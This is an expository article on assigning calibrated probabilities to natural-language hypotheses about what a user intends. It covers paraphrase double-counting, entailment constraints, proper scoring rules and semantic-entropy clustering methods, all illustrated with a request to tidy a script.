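# Assigning Calibrated Probabilities to Hypotheses Written as Sentences

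## Sentences, events and probabilities

An AI assistant often has to act on a request that could mean several things. It can write out the possible meanings as ordinary sentences, such as "the user wants the formatting cleaned up", and give each one a probability. Each sentence is then a hypothesis about what the user intends. The language models behind most current assistants can easily write plausible sentences about almost any request, but assigning the probabilities is harder. Probability theory assigns probabilities to events, which either happen or do not. Everyday sentences are awkward to treat as events because two of them may mean the same thing, one may be a special case of another, and some have no sharp line between true and false.

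It helps to consider several sentences, not only the most likely one, because acting on a wrong guess can do harm. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that an agent that executes an ambiguous request without asking may misread the user, sometimes with irreversible consequences. Their system, REVOIR, keeps a short list of possible intents in plain language. A language model proposes the intents and scores how well each fits the conversation so far, and REVOIR uses the weighted list to decide whether to act or ask a question first. The list has to be short because English can express too many intents to enumerate.

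*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) observes that existing mechanisms tend to settle on a single interpretation and act on it, even though the user may not yet know exactly what they want. It also warns that presenting many interpretations without showing which ones are plausible could overwhelm the user. Each interpretation, written as a sentence, therefore needs a weight with a defined meaning.

### A request with five readings

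Suppose a user hands an assistant a program file and writes "tidy up this script". Given everything the assistant has to go on, let the probabilities of what the user wants be these:

| Intent cell | Probability |
|---|---|
| Formatting cleaned, in no particular style | .30 |
| Formatted to the team's style guide | .25 |
| Logic restructured for readability | .30 |
| Unused functions deleted | .10 |
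| Anything else | .05 |

The five rows form a partition: a division of all the possibilities into cells, exactly one of which is true. The last row is a catch-all, there so that the cells cover every case. (A real user might well want clean formatting and the dead code gone. The example sets such mixtures aside.)

In mathematics, an event is a set of possibilities, here a set of cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the standard rules, which go back to Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933. No event has a negative probability. The set of all possibilities has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The encyclopedia also gives a version for sentences of a formal language, where the addition rule applies only to sentences that are logically incompatible. That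 condition is easy to check in a formal language but not in English.

The assistant now writes five hypotheses of its own. Each has the same probability as its event, the set of cells in which the hypothesis is true.

| | The user... | True in | Probability | Divided by 1.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | "wants the formatting cleaned up" | both formatting cells | .55 | .306 |
| S2 | "wants the layout tidied" | both formatting cells | .55 | .306 |
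| S3 | "wants it formatted to the team's style guide" | the style-guide cell | .25 | .139 |
| S4 | "wants the code made simpler" | the restructuring cell, perhaps also the deletion cell | .30 to .40, here .35 | .194 |
| S5 | "wants unused functions deleted" | the deletion cell | .10 | .056 |

The probabilities add up to 1.80, which is not in itself an error, because more than one of the sentences can be true. If the user has the style guide in mind, for instance, S1, S2 and S3 are all true. For any list of sentences, the sum of their probabilities is the expected number that are true. The sum has to be 1 only if the list is itself a partition.

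The harm comes from trying to correct the total. A programmer who expects the probabilities to sum to 1 will be tempted to divide each one by 1.80, as in the last column, which lowers S5 from .10 to about .056 even though nothing about the user has changed. If the assistant thinks of one more way to say S1, the total rises to 2.35 and S5 falls to about .043. The apparent probability that the user wants code deleted now depends on how many ways the assistant has found to talk about whitespace. This matters because S5 is the risky reading, in which the assistant deletes part of the user's work.

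This kind of division is ordinary practice. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes a conversational planner that starts from a list of candidates, measures the similarity between each candidate and the conversation, and sets

b₀(cᵢ) = exp(sim(cᵢ, h₀)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(cⱼ, h₀)),

where h₀ is the conversation at the start and the sum runs over the whole list. The results add up to 1 by construction. That is reasonable when the candidates are true rivals, only one of which can be right. With S1 to S5 as the candidates, the two formatting sentences would probably score about alike, and each would collect a full share for the same meaning.

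The list has three defects. S1 and S2 are paraphrases that describe the same event, so adding up the probabilities in the list counts that event twice.

Anyone who wants the script in the team's style wants its formatting cleaned up, so S3 entails S1. Every cell in the event for S3 therefore lies inside the event for S1, and P(S3) cannot exceed P(S1). The two hypotheses also do not compete, and evidence for S3 is evidence for S1.

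S4 is vague. If the user wants unused functions deleted, even somebody who knew every fact about the user would have to ask what "simpler" means before saying whether S4 is true. Two competent programmers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the word. The probability of S4 is .30 on one reading and .40 on the other. The .35 is a compromise, and whether it is legitimate depends on one's theory of vagueness.

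### What a language model assigns probabilities to

A language model takes in some text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Multiplying these along a sentence gives the sentence's string probability, the probability that the model produces exactly that wording:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · p(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) · ...

where x is the prompt and z₁, z₂ and so on are the tokens of the sentence z. This is a perfectly good probability and obeys all of Kolmogorov's rules. But the event it belongs to is "the model writes these words next", which is a different event from "the user wants unused functions deleted". *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the same point about belief: a model is steeped in probabilities, but they concern the next token and not the strength of any belief.

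A medical example from Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, shows that a model's probabilities for individual phrases can change while the total for their shared meaning does not. Suppose "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" describe the same state of a patient. A model gives the phrases probabilities of .45 and .15 under one prompt, and .20 and .40 under a reworded prompt with the same information. The most likely phrase changes, but the total stays at .60. Dixon's remedy begins with a map, fixed in advance, that assigns each phrase to the state it expresses and puts phrases that fit none of the declared states in a separate category.

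The .60 measures how much of the model's language is urgent language, which is still not the probability that the patient is urgent. In Dixon's illustration, which uses invented figures, calibration on separate cases changes the .60 to .51. Grouping the words correctly does not ensure that the resulting number is the right probability for the patient.

### Three numbers for one sentence

There are at least three numbers that somebody could read off a model and call "the probability of S5".

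The string probability is the easiest to obtain but also the hardest to use, partly because it shrinks as the text gets longer. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) calculate that a 50-word passage whose words each have a probability of .8 has a total probability of about .000014, whether or not it is true. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid using string probabilities to weight intents partly because typos and text length affect them. Even after correcting for length, the score can depend heavily on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. They scored the answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which corrects for length. The score averaged .149 after the bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced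 the answer. Those averages come from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answering short factual questions, but the choice of context also mattered in checks on models of up to 72 billion parameters.

Keeling and Street raise several objections to asking a model whether a sentence is true and treating the probability of the token "Yes" as the probability of the sentence. "Yes" has synonyms, such as "sure" and "absolutely", so their probabilities should be added. Some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens (their examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke"), so the sum should be divided by the total for all the ways of saying yes or no. But "probably" and "unsure" are neither affirmations nor irrelevant, and there is no obvious way to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably". The probabilities also change if the question is "Is it true that...?" instead of "Did...?". Keeling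 and Street want to know whether a model has degrees of belief at all, which is a stricter question than an assistant's designer needs to answer, but their objections apply to both questions.

Sampled confidence deals with the variety of wordings directly. One puts the same question to the model many times and counts how many answers share a meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the formal version. A collapsing function B sends each wording to its semantic class, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all land together. The probability of class k is then the sum of the string probabilities of everything in it:

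P(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), over all strings z with B(z) = k.

The share of samples that fall in the class estimates this sum. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 answers about who directed *Fight Club*, its sampled confidence in Fincher is .95. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning, uses the same grouping.

That share depends on settings that have nothing to do with films. Temperature, a number the operator chooses, flattens or sharpens the model's distribution before each token is drawn. Another common setting limits the draw to the few most likely tokens, and Keeling and Street note that a tight enough limit almost guarantees consistent answers. They suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and leaving the draw unrestricted. This removes the distortion, but it gives no reason to think the shares reflect anything beyond what the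 model tends to say. If a model guesses "delete the unused functions" in a tenth of its samples, that share is the right probability for S5 only if about a tenth of such users want that.

The stated probability, which the literature also calls verbalized confidence, is the number the model writes when someone asks how likely a sentence is to be true. This number is sampled like any other generated text, so it could have come out differently, and it also depends on wording. Kim and Kang gave models correct trivia answers in two accepted forms, the reference form and an alias, and the stated probability was .114 higher on average for the reference form. Paraphrases such as S1 and S2 may likewise receive different stated probabilities.

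The stated probability can also differ greatly from the others. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared confidence readings on the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question. The models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence read from their token probabilities. These models answered only 16 to 29% of the questions correctly, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to what stronger models would show. The gap does show that stated confidence and token probabilities are not interchangeable.

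None of the three numbers is by definition the chance that the sentence is true. Dixon states that the phrase probability and the printed number are separate measurements, and does not assume that either equals the other or the probability of the underlying state. Any of the three might be a good estimate, but that has to be tested by experiment for a given model and prompt.

Philosophers usually separate three concepts of probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as the support that evidence gives to a claim, an agent's degree of confidence, and a physical feature of the world, like the tendency of an atom to decay. The .10 on deletion fits the first two better than the third, because the user in the example already wants something definite and the assistant is uncertain what it is, having only one line of text. The number can be useful whether or not the model "really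 believes" the hypothesis to degree .10, provided that, over many requests, hypotheses given .10 are true about 10% of the time.

### Calibration, coherence and scores

By the standard definition, probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies over many requests, so 70% of all the claims given a probability of 70% are true. A single request can't show whether probabilities are calibrated. If the user who asked for a tidy script did want functions deleted, that alone doesn't make the .10 assigned to that claim wrong.

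Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. An assistant that gave the same five cell probabilities to everybody who wrote "tidy up this script" could be perfectly calibrated while ignoring everything else in the conversation. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) therefore pairs calibration with sharpness, which is how strongly a forecast concentrates on a few possibilities. The aim is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

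Coherence is a different virtue, and one can check it without knowing what any user wanted. Probabilities are coherent if, across related sentences, they jointly obey the rules of probability. An assistant that gives S1 .55 and S2 .40 is incoherent if the two mean the same thing, and so is one that gives S3 more than S1. Coherent probabilities may still be badly wrong. For example, an assistant breaks no rule by putting .90 on deletion and .025 on each of the other four cells.

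To grade forecasts one needs a score, and the score has to reward honesty. Suppose the assistant's reward were simply the probability it had given to the cell that turned out true. By its own lights, the honest forecast above would earn .30² + .25² + .30² + .10² + .05² = .255 on average. Putting everything on the first cell would earn .30. Exaggeration pays. A proper scoring rule is one under which it never does: the expected score is best when the forecaster reports its actual probabilities. The two usual ones, in the form Gneiting and Raftery give them, are

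Brier score: S(p, i) = −Σⱼ (δᵢⱼ − pⱼ)²

Logarithmic score: S(p, i) = log pᵢ

where i is the cell that turned out true, pⱼ is the probability given to cell j, and δᵢⱼ is 1 for the true cell and 0 for the rest. If the user wanted functions deleted, the honest forecast scores −1.055 on the Brier rule and −2.30 on the logarithmic one (with natural logarithms). If the user wanted plain formatting, it scores −.655 and −1.20. Higher is better here. Many authors flip the sign and treat the score as a penalty, a split in convention that *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, along with the fact that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic one.

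Both formulas assume cells that exclude each other, so the row of numbers for S1 to S5 cannot go into them as it stands. One can score the partition, or treat each sentence as a yes-or-no question of its own. For a single question the Brier penalty is (1 − r)² if the sentence is true and r² if it is false, where r is the reported probability. When the actual probability is q, the expected penalty works out as

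q(1 − q) + (r − q)²,

which is smallest at r = q, so honesty is the best policy.

The same formula shows how much the bad division increases the expected penalty. Reporting .056 for S5 when the chance is .10 adds about .002 to an expected penalty of .09, and about .015 to one of .325 on the logarithmic score. An error that nearly halves the probability of the one destructive reading would be easy to miss in an average score.

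## When two sentences count as the same hypothesis

A program that collects guesses from a language model needs a rule for treating different strings as the same hypothesis when they mean the same thing. For example, a human reader easily sees that S1 ("the user wants the formatting cleaned up") and S2 ("the user wants the layout tidied") have the same meaning, but the program has only two different strings.

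### Synonyms that compete for probability

Researchers ran into this problem with multiple-choice tests, where they took the option with the highest string probability as the model's answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed why this can go wrong. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub", which is not an option. Because all strings share a total probability of 1, the probability given to "bathtub" is not available to "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" may get a higher probability. A rare wording is enough to cause the error. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it favoured "Canada" when the other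 option was written "U.S. of A."

Their remedy was to divide out how common the wording is:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | "? the answer is:")

An odd phrase like "whirlpool bath" has a small denominator, so its rarity no longer counts against it. Using the ratio raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of common-sense questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on a set of easy science questions. A more basic drawback is that the ratio can be greater than 1, so it can rank hypotheses but can't give the probability of any of them.

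Two years later, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much harm the competition could do. They defined its size as the probability that synonyms take from the listed options:

SFC = Σ [P(any wording of option ℓ) − P(ℓ as listed)], summed over the options.

Nobody can list every wording of a hypothesis, but the total probability of the unlisted wordings can't exceed what the listed ones leave over. Suppose "whirlpool bath" gets .55 and "puddle" gets .35. Even if the remaining .10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the puddle hypothesis would only reach .45, so competition between wordings could not have changed the answer in this case.

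Pushing the probability outside the list towards zero is easy, but it does not always improve accuracy. When Wiegreffe and colleagues put lettered options in the prompt along with one worked example, nearly all the probability moved onto the list for all six models they tested. Yet two models trained only to predict the next token, OPT 30B and a mid-sized GPT-3, were most accurate when the least probability was on the list. Models trained to follow instructions were more accurate when they saw the options.

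A breakdown of the results on MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, suggests why. Showing the models the options without the question raised the total probability they put on those options from 0% to 67% on average, but raised accuracy only from 24% to 30%, where guessing would get 25%. Adding the question raised that probability by 3 more points and accuracy by 12. The options mostly affect which wordings a model uses, and it still needs the question to pick the right idea.

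So an assistant's designer could put S1 to S5 in a prompt and have a modern model choose a letter. That would deal with synonyms that are not on the list, but S1 and S2 are both on it and would now compete with each other.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

The alternative is to let the model write freely and then group the sentences that mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced a method for this, called semantic entropy, in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method has four steps.

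1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Sort the answers into semantic classes. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. A second model makes this judgement. It sees the question and both answers, and returns "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral" for each direction.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each class.
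4. Compute the entropy of the class probabilities, H = −Σ P(k) log P(k). It is zero if one class has everything and highest if the classes are equally likely.

Step 2 has to include the question, because "Paris" isn't a claim on its own and so entails nothing. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that gives "Paris" a probability of .5, "It's Paris" .4 and "London" .1. The entropy (with natural logarithms) is .94 over the three strings but .33 over the two meanings, which better reflects how little doubt there is.

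The inventors of semantic entropy wanted to predict when a model's answer is wrong, and they measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For an uncertainty score, this is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives .5 and a perfect score gives 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues report .790 for semantic entropy and .691 for entropy computed without sorting answers into classes. That is good evidence that the classes are meaningful. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so this result is little evidence of whether classes with a probability of .6 are right about 60% of the time. An assistant weighing up intents needs the class probabilities from step 3 more than the entropy.

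### Why length-normalised scores are not probabilities

Step 3 has a pitfall. Both papers correct for length with length-normalised scores, which are geometric means of token probabilities, as Kim and Kang did. Both note that this has worked well in experiments but has little theoretical justification.

Length normalisation badly distorts class probabilities. Suppose a model gives a formatting answer with probability .5, always in the same four-token wording. It gives a restructuring answer with probability .5 too, but splits this equally between two four-token wordings, each with probability .25. After normalisation, the formatting wording scores .5^(1/4) = .84 and each restructuring wording scores .25^(1/4) = .71. The two restructuring scores add up to 1.41, which is above the maximum probability of 1.

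Because totals can exceed 1, Farquhar and colleagues rescale them to add up to 1. In this example, rescaling gives .37 to formatting and .63 to restructuring, when each should have .50. True string probabilities don't have this problem, because an idea's probability is divided among its wordings, and adding them recovers it. Geometric means aren't divided this way, so adding them favors the idea with more wordings, which is the reverse of surface form competition.

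The simplest solution is to count how many sampled answers fall into each class. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a "discrete" version that uses each class's share of the samples instead of token probabilities, and it detected errors about as well as the version with token probabilities.

### Ten samples

Say an assistant samples ten guesses about the user who wrote "tidy up this script".

| The user wants... | Samples | Share of this string | Semantic class | Share of the class |
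|---|---|---|---|---|
| the formatting cleaned up (S1) | 4 | .4 | formatting | .6 |
| the layout tidied (S2) | 2 | .2 | formatting | (same class) |
| the logic restructured | 3 | .3 | restructuring | .3 |
| unused functions deleted | 1 | .1 | deletion | .1 |

With logarithms to base 2, the entropy over strings is

−(.4 log₂ .4 + .2 log₂ .2 + .3 log₂ .3 + .1 log₂ .1) = 1.85 bits,

and over classes it is

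−(.6 log₂ .6 + .3 log₂ .3 + .1 log₂ .1) = 1.30 bits.

The first figure is the entropy of about 3.6 equally likely options, and the second is that of about 2.5. The .55-bit difference comes entirely from the variation between S1 and S2, which is no reason to hesitate about what to do.

Sorting the samples into classes can also change which hypothesis ranks first. If the six formatting samples had come in three wordings of two samples each, "restructured" would have been the most common string, with .3, but formatting would still have been the most common class, with .6. Whether .6 is the right probability for this user depends on how well such shares match how often the hypotheses turn out to be true. An intent that appears in none of the ten samples gets zero, however plausible it is.

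### How sorting goes wrong

The ten-sample example assumed that the sorting was correct. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. This accuracy is good for short factual answers, but the remaining errors can spread because of how the algorithm uses each judgement.

Sentences can be grouped into classes by meaning only if "means the same as" is symmetric and transitive, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains. Transitive means that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Two-way entailment is transitive, but a trained model's judgments of it may not be. To save work, the algorithm assumes transitivity and compares each new answer with only one member of each existing class (Farquhar and colleagues use the first), opening a new class if nothing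 matches. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes the same procedure.

If transitivity fails, the result depends on the order in which the answers arrive. Suppose the two S2 samples had read "wants the script tidied". An entailment model might match that with "formatting cleaned up" and also with "logic restructured", but not match those two with each other. The same ten samples can then produce any of these:

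| Order of arrival | Resulting classes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| formatting, tidied, restructured | formatting + tidied .6, restructured .3, deleted .1 | 1.30 bits |
| restructured, tidied, formatting | restructured + tidied .5, formatting .4, deleted .1 | 1.36 bits |
| tidied, formatting, restructured | all three together .9, deleted .1 | .47 bits |

The class that contains "formatting cleaned up" gets .6, .4 or .9, depending only on the order. At .9, the assistant would look nearly certain of an interpretation that nobody could act on, because it covers both whitespace and program logic. Comparing every pair would reveal the conflict but not resolve it.

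Some rules for sameness are not transitive, even with a perfect judge. To check claims in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if either entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under that rule, "in the team's style" and "in Google's style" would each match S1 but not each other.

Another approach uses distance instead of entailment. A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The program also needs a threshold for how far apart two sentences can be and still count as the same hypothesis. The sentences themselves don't determine this threshold, so it has to be set some other way. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification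 via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) describes a version in which a low distance threshold requires close agreement within a group and a high one allows broad groups.

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, used cross-validation to choose the cut-offs that best predicted wrong answers, separately for each model and set of questions. Their method had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 settings, often by a small margin. Each group is represented by one of the actual answers, which suits an assistant well because every group comes with a readable sentence. The tuning is harder to carry over to an assistant, because it requires questions with known answers and the best cut-off for predicting trivia errors may not be the one that separates what users want.

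Neither approach is clearly better at sorting sentences. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic classes with a human rater's, using several measures of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Two-way entailment judged by a language model scored between .71 and .86 and a method based on embeddings scored between .60 and .88, with neither ahead on every measure.

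Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty are forms of clustering. Bad clusters inflate the uncertainty by splitting one consistent belief into several, and even good clusters measure only whether the model's answers agree with each other. The paper also compares which questions different methods ranked as most uncertain for one model. Of all the questions that either semantic entropy or a method based on a graph of similarities placed in its top 10%, only 13% were in the top 10% of both. Clustering seems a stretch as a description of methods that ask a model whether its answer is true, but it is fair for methods that group sampled answers. The low overlap should worry anyone who planned to rely on a single method.

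### Comparing two answers and summarising all the comparisons

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, locate the weakness more precisely by splitting every method of this family into two parts. An *operator* scores how far two answers agree, and an *aggregator* turns the table of all such scores into one measure of uncertainty. Entropy over classes is one of several aggregators. Most earlier work invented new aggregators and borrowed the operator from some other task.

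To test the borrowed operators, they built sets of 1,000 answer pairs for which they knew what the score should be:

| Operator | Pairs compared | Should be | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | a correct answer, and the same answer with the key fact changed | low | .91 |
| The answering model's own internal representations | contradictory answers with the same ending ("Paris/Madrid is the capital.") | low | .87 |
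| Entailment model | two correct answers of very different lengths | high | .29 |
| Entailment model | a correct sentence, and the bare name | high | .27 |

The first row is a reason for caution about evidence for the embedding approach. If contradictory answers have an average cosine similarity of .91, a high score shows mainly that two answers are about the same topic. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) shows that two-way entailment can separate answers that plainly agree. "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body" fail the entailment test but have a cosine similarity of .974, which may mainly reflect their shared topic. "The user wants unused functions deleted" and "the user wants unused functions kept" would probably score high too, and an assistant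 that treated them as the same hypothesis could delete code the user wanted to keep.

Hoche and colleagues then trained an operator to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. They sampled many answers to each of a set of factual questions from one model, and had another model mark each answer right or wrong. Two right answers to the same question must mean the same thing, and a right answer and a wrong one must differ in meaning, so nobody had to label meanings to create the training pairs. The encoder takes each answer together with its question, and training pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. Two wrong answers were never used as a matching pair in training, yet the operator scored two ways of saying that the capital of France is Madrid at .980. It therefore seems to have learned to detect sameness of meaning and not just correctness.

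They put the new operator into existing methods, left the aggregators unchanged, and ran them on 18 combinations of models and question sets, some of them with images. The operator helped in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best earlier method had an average AUROC of .68, and the best with the new operator reached .76. Semantic entropy rose from .610 to .726. Retraining the encoder without the questions lowered the best average from .759 to .742, so including the question helps but accounts for only a small part of the gain. The choice of wrong answers to train on mattered more. The average was only .705 when the mismatched pairs came from different questions, presumably because an encoder can tell those apart by topic.

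There is strong evidence that the operator matters, since nothing else changed. The size of the gain is less certain. With the entailment model, semantic entropy averaged only .577 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, while Raveendran and colleagues report .78 to .79 on the same set with two other small models. The entailment model may have performed unusually poorly on the answers in the Hoche study, which would leave more room for improvement.

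The training recipe also depends on each question having one right answer. Different hypotheses about intent can both be right, as S1 and S3 can, so training a comparer for intents would require a different source of matching pairs.

### Similarity by degrees

If hard classes cause so much trouble, one option is to do without them. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object that semantic entropy treats "apple" as being as different from "granny smith" as from "house". Their method keeps the degrees of similarity. It puts them in a matrix K, called a kernel, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and takes the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics:

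VNE(K) = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K, a set of numbers that here are never negative and add up to 1.

A case with two answers shows what this does. Let an assistant sample S1 once and S2 once, and let their similarity be s. The matrix is

K = ½ × [1, s; s, 1], with eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

If the similarity s between two answers is 0, they are unrelated and the entropy is 1 bit. If s is 1, they count as the same answer and the entropy is 0. Sorting answers into hard classes allows only these two results. With s = .8, the eigenvalues are .9 and .1 and the entropy is .47 bits, so an uncertain match reduces the entropy without eliminating it. The real method builds K from a graph of entailment scores, which takes more work but has the same effect. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is the special case in which similarity is all or nothing.

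Grading seems to help with spotting errors. In tests by Hoche and colleagues, a version of kernel entropy averaged .677 and semantic entropy averaged .610 when both used entailment models. With the trained operator, the averages were .756 and .726, so the advantage shrinks when the sentence comparisons are better.

A serious drawback for an assistant, though, is that no number in the calculation is the probability that the user wants the formatting cleaned up. The eigenvalue .9 goes with an equal blend of both sentences, and .1 with the contrast between them, so neither is the probability of S1 or S2. Raveendran and colleagues similarly object that kernel entropy does not show which groups of answers exist. The average cosine similarity that Grewal and colleagues propose has the same limitation. An assistant could use either measure to detect that its guesses are scattered, but not to find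 that deletion has a probability of .10.

*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* keeps the groups but lets an answer belong partly to several of them. If the two "script tidied" samples counted half towards formatting and half towards restructuring, the shares would be .5, .4 and .1, whatever order the samples came in. These shares are again probabilities for named hypotheses. However, the half weights would come from distances between embeddings, and we would need separate evidence that they match how often people who say "tidied" mean each of these.

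### The same for what purpose?

Whether two sentences count as the same hypothesis depends partly on context. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and sometimes wrote "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The algorithm put these answers in different classes and flagged the model as uncertain. This error didn't result from a bad entailment model. Farquhar and colleagues remark that the distinction probably didn't matter here but would in some contexts.

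The strictest standard is logical equivalence, which requires the sentences to be true in exactly the same possible cases. S1 and S2 fail it if every conceivable case counts, because code formatting includes choices that are hardly layout, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. If a user wanted only the quotation marks made consistent, S1 would be true and S2 false. The five-cell partition in the previous section has no separate cell for that user, so within it the sentences describe the same event. That partition was a choice, and a designer of formatting tools might draw the cells differently.

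Under a looser standard, two sentences count as the same hypothesis if they give the same answer to a particular question. This is roughly what the entailment prompt of Farquhar and colleagues tests, and what the Hoche encoder learns. If the question is "Should the assistant change the formatting, the logic or the set of functions?", S1, S2 and S3 all give the same answer. If the question is "Which style should the formatting follow?", only S3 answers it. Neither question separates S1 from S2, which suggests that they are safe to merge. Whether to merge S3 with them depends on which question the assistant needs answered.

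Because an assistant has to act, we could treat two hypotheses as the same if the best action is the same under both. Kuhn and colleagues give a similar reason for grouping texts by meaning, which is that decisions usually depend on what a text means and not on its wording. S1 and S2 pass this test because the assistant would run the same formatting tool either way. S1 and S3 pass only if the project has a settings file that gives the tool the team's rules.

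The action test can merge hypotheses that an assistant needs to tell apart. If a cautious assistant would do best to check with the user before either restructuring the logic or deleting functions, the test treats those two hypotheses as one with a probability of .40, and the assistant can no longer tell what to check. A stricter version merges two hypotheses only if every available action, not just the best one, is equally good under both. It keeps these two separate, because deleting functions is right under one and harmful under the other, but it still merges S1 and S2. This version seems the best guide to how finely an assistant should divide up intents, although the designer must list the actions and judge how good each would be. The question test needs less preparation and is easier to automate.

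Whichever standard a designer picks, applying it to one sentence at a time is safer than applying it to pairs. Dixon's map from phrases to patient states, fixed in advance, works this way, and a collapsing function for intents could do the same by assigning each new sentence directly to a cell. Two sentences are then the same hypothesis exactly when they are assigned to the same cell, so sameness is transitive and doesn't depend on the order in which the sentences arrive. The designer has to know the main cells beforehand and assign everything else to the catch-all. A sentence such as S4, "wants the code made simpler", still doesn't belong to any single cell.

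## When one hypothesis is a more specific version of another

S3 ("the user wants it formatted to the team's style guide") entails S1 ("the user wants the formatting cleaned up"), so it can't be the more probable of the two. In general, if sentence A entails sentence B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A),

and the last term cannot be negative. In the example, .55 = .25 + .30, where the .30 is the probability that the user wants clean formatting in no particular style.

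The best-known case is the conjunction rule. "A and B" entails both A and B, so it can't be more probable than either one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the general rule into a test. A model must get the second step right to get a two-step question right, so its confidence on the whole question should not exceed its confidence on the second step when the prompt supplies the answer to the first.

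The .25 on S3 is already part of the .55 on S1, so the two should not be treated as mutually exclusive. If the user adds "you know how our team likes it" and S3 rises to .90, S1 must rise to at least .90 too. A program that made the two share a total of 1 would leave at most .10 for S1, even though the user's remark made S1 more likely.

### Samples at different levels of detail

Suppose a model guesses S1 in 30% of its samples, S3 in 25%, "the logic restructured" in 30%, "unused functions deleted" in 10% and something else in 5%. Two-way entailment puts S1 and S3 in separate classes, because S3 entails S1 but S1 does not entail S3. S1 therefore gets a probability of 0.30, the same as "the logic restructured", although 55% of the samples support it.

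Extra detail makes this worse. If a third of the S1 samples had specified four-space indentation, they would form a separate class. S1 would drop to .20 and restructuring would rank first, even though as many samples as before were about formatting.

Counting each sample towards every sentence it entails gives S1 its .55. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) measures uncertainty with a graph of the logical relations between answers, including one-way entailment. In one example, a model had to name the Greek god who gave Cassandra the gift of prophecy, and its answers included "Apollo" and "the god of prophecy, apollo". The answers agree, so the uncertainty should be 0. The graph method gave 0, while semantic entropy was .17 and kernel language entropy was .89. None of the three measures gives a probability for any single sentence.

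The .25 for S3 is a minimum. One-way counting does not count samples that read only "formatting cleaned up" toward S3, though some of them may represent users who want the style guide.

### Adding up cells

The most direct fix is to assign probabilities only to intent cells and, for each sentence, add up the probabilities of the cells it covers, which is how S1 got .55 in the original example. The ordering rule then holds automatically, however many sentences the assistant writes.

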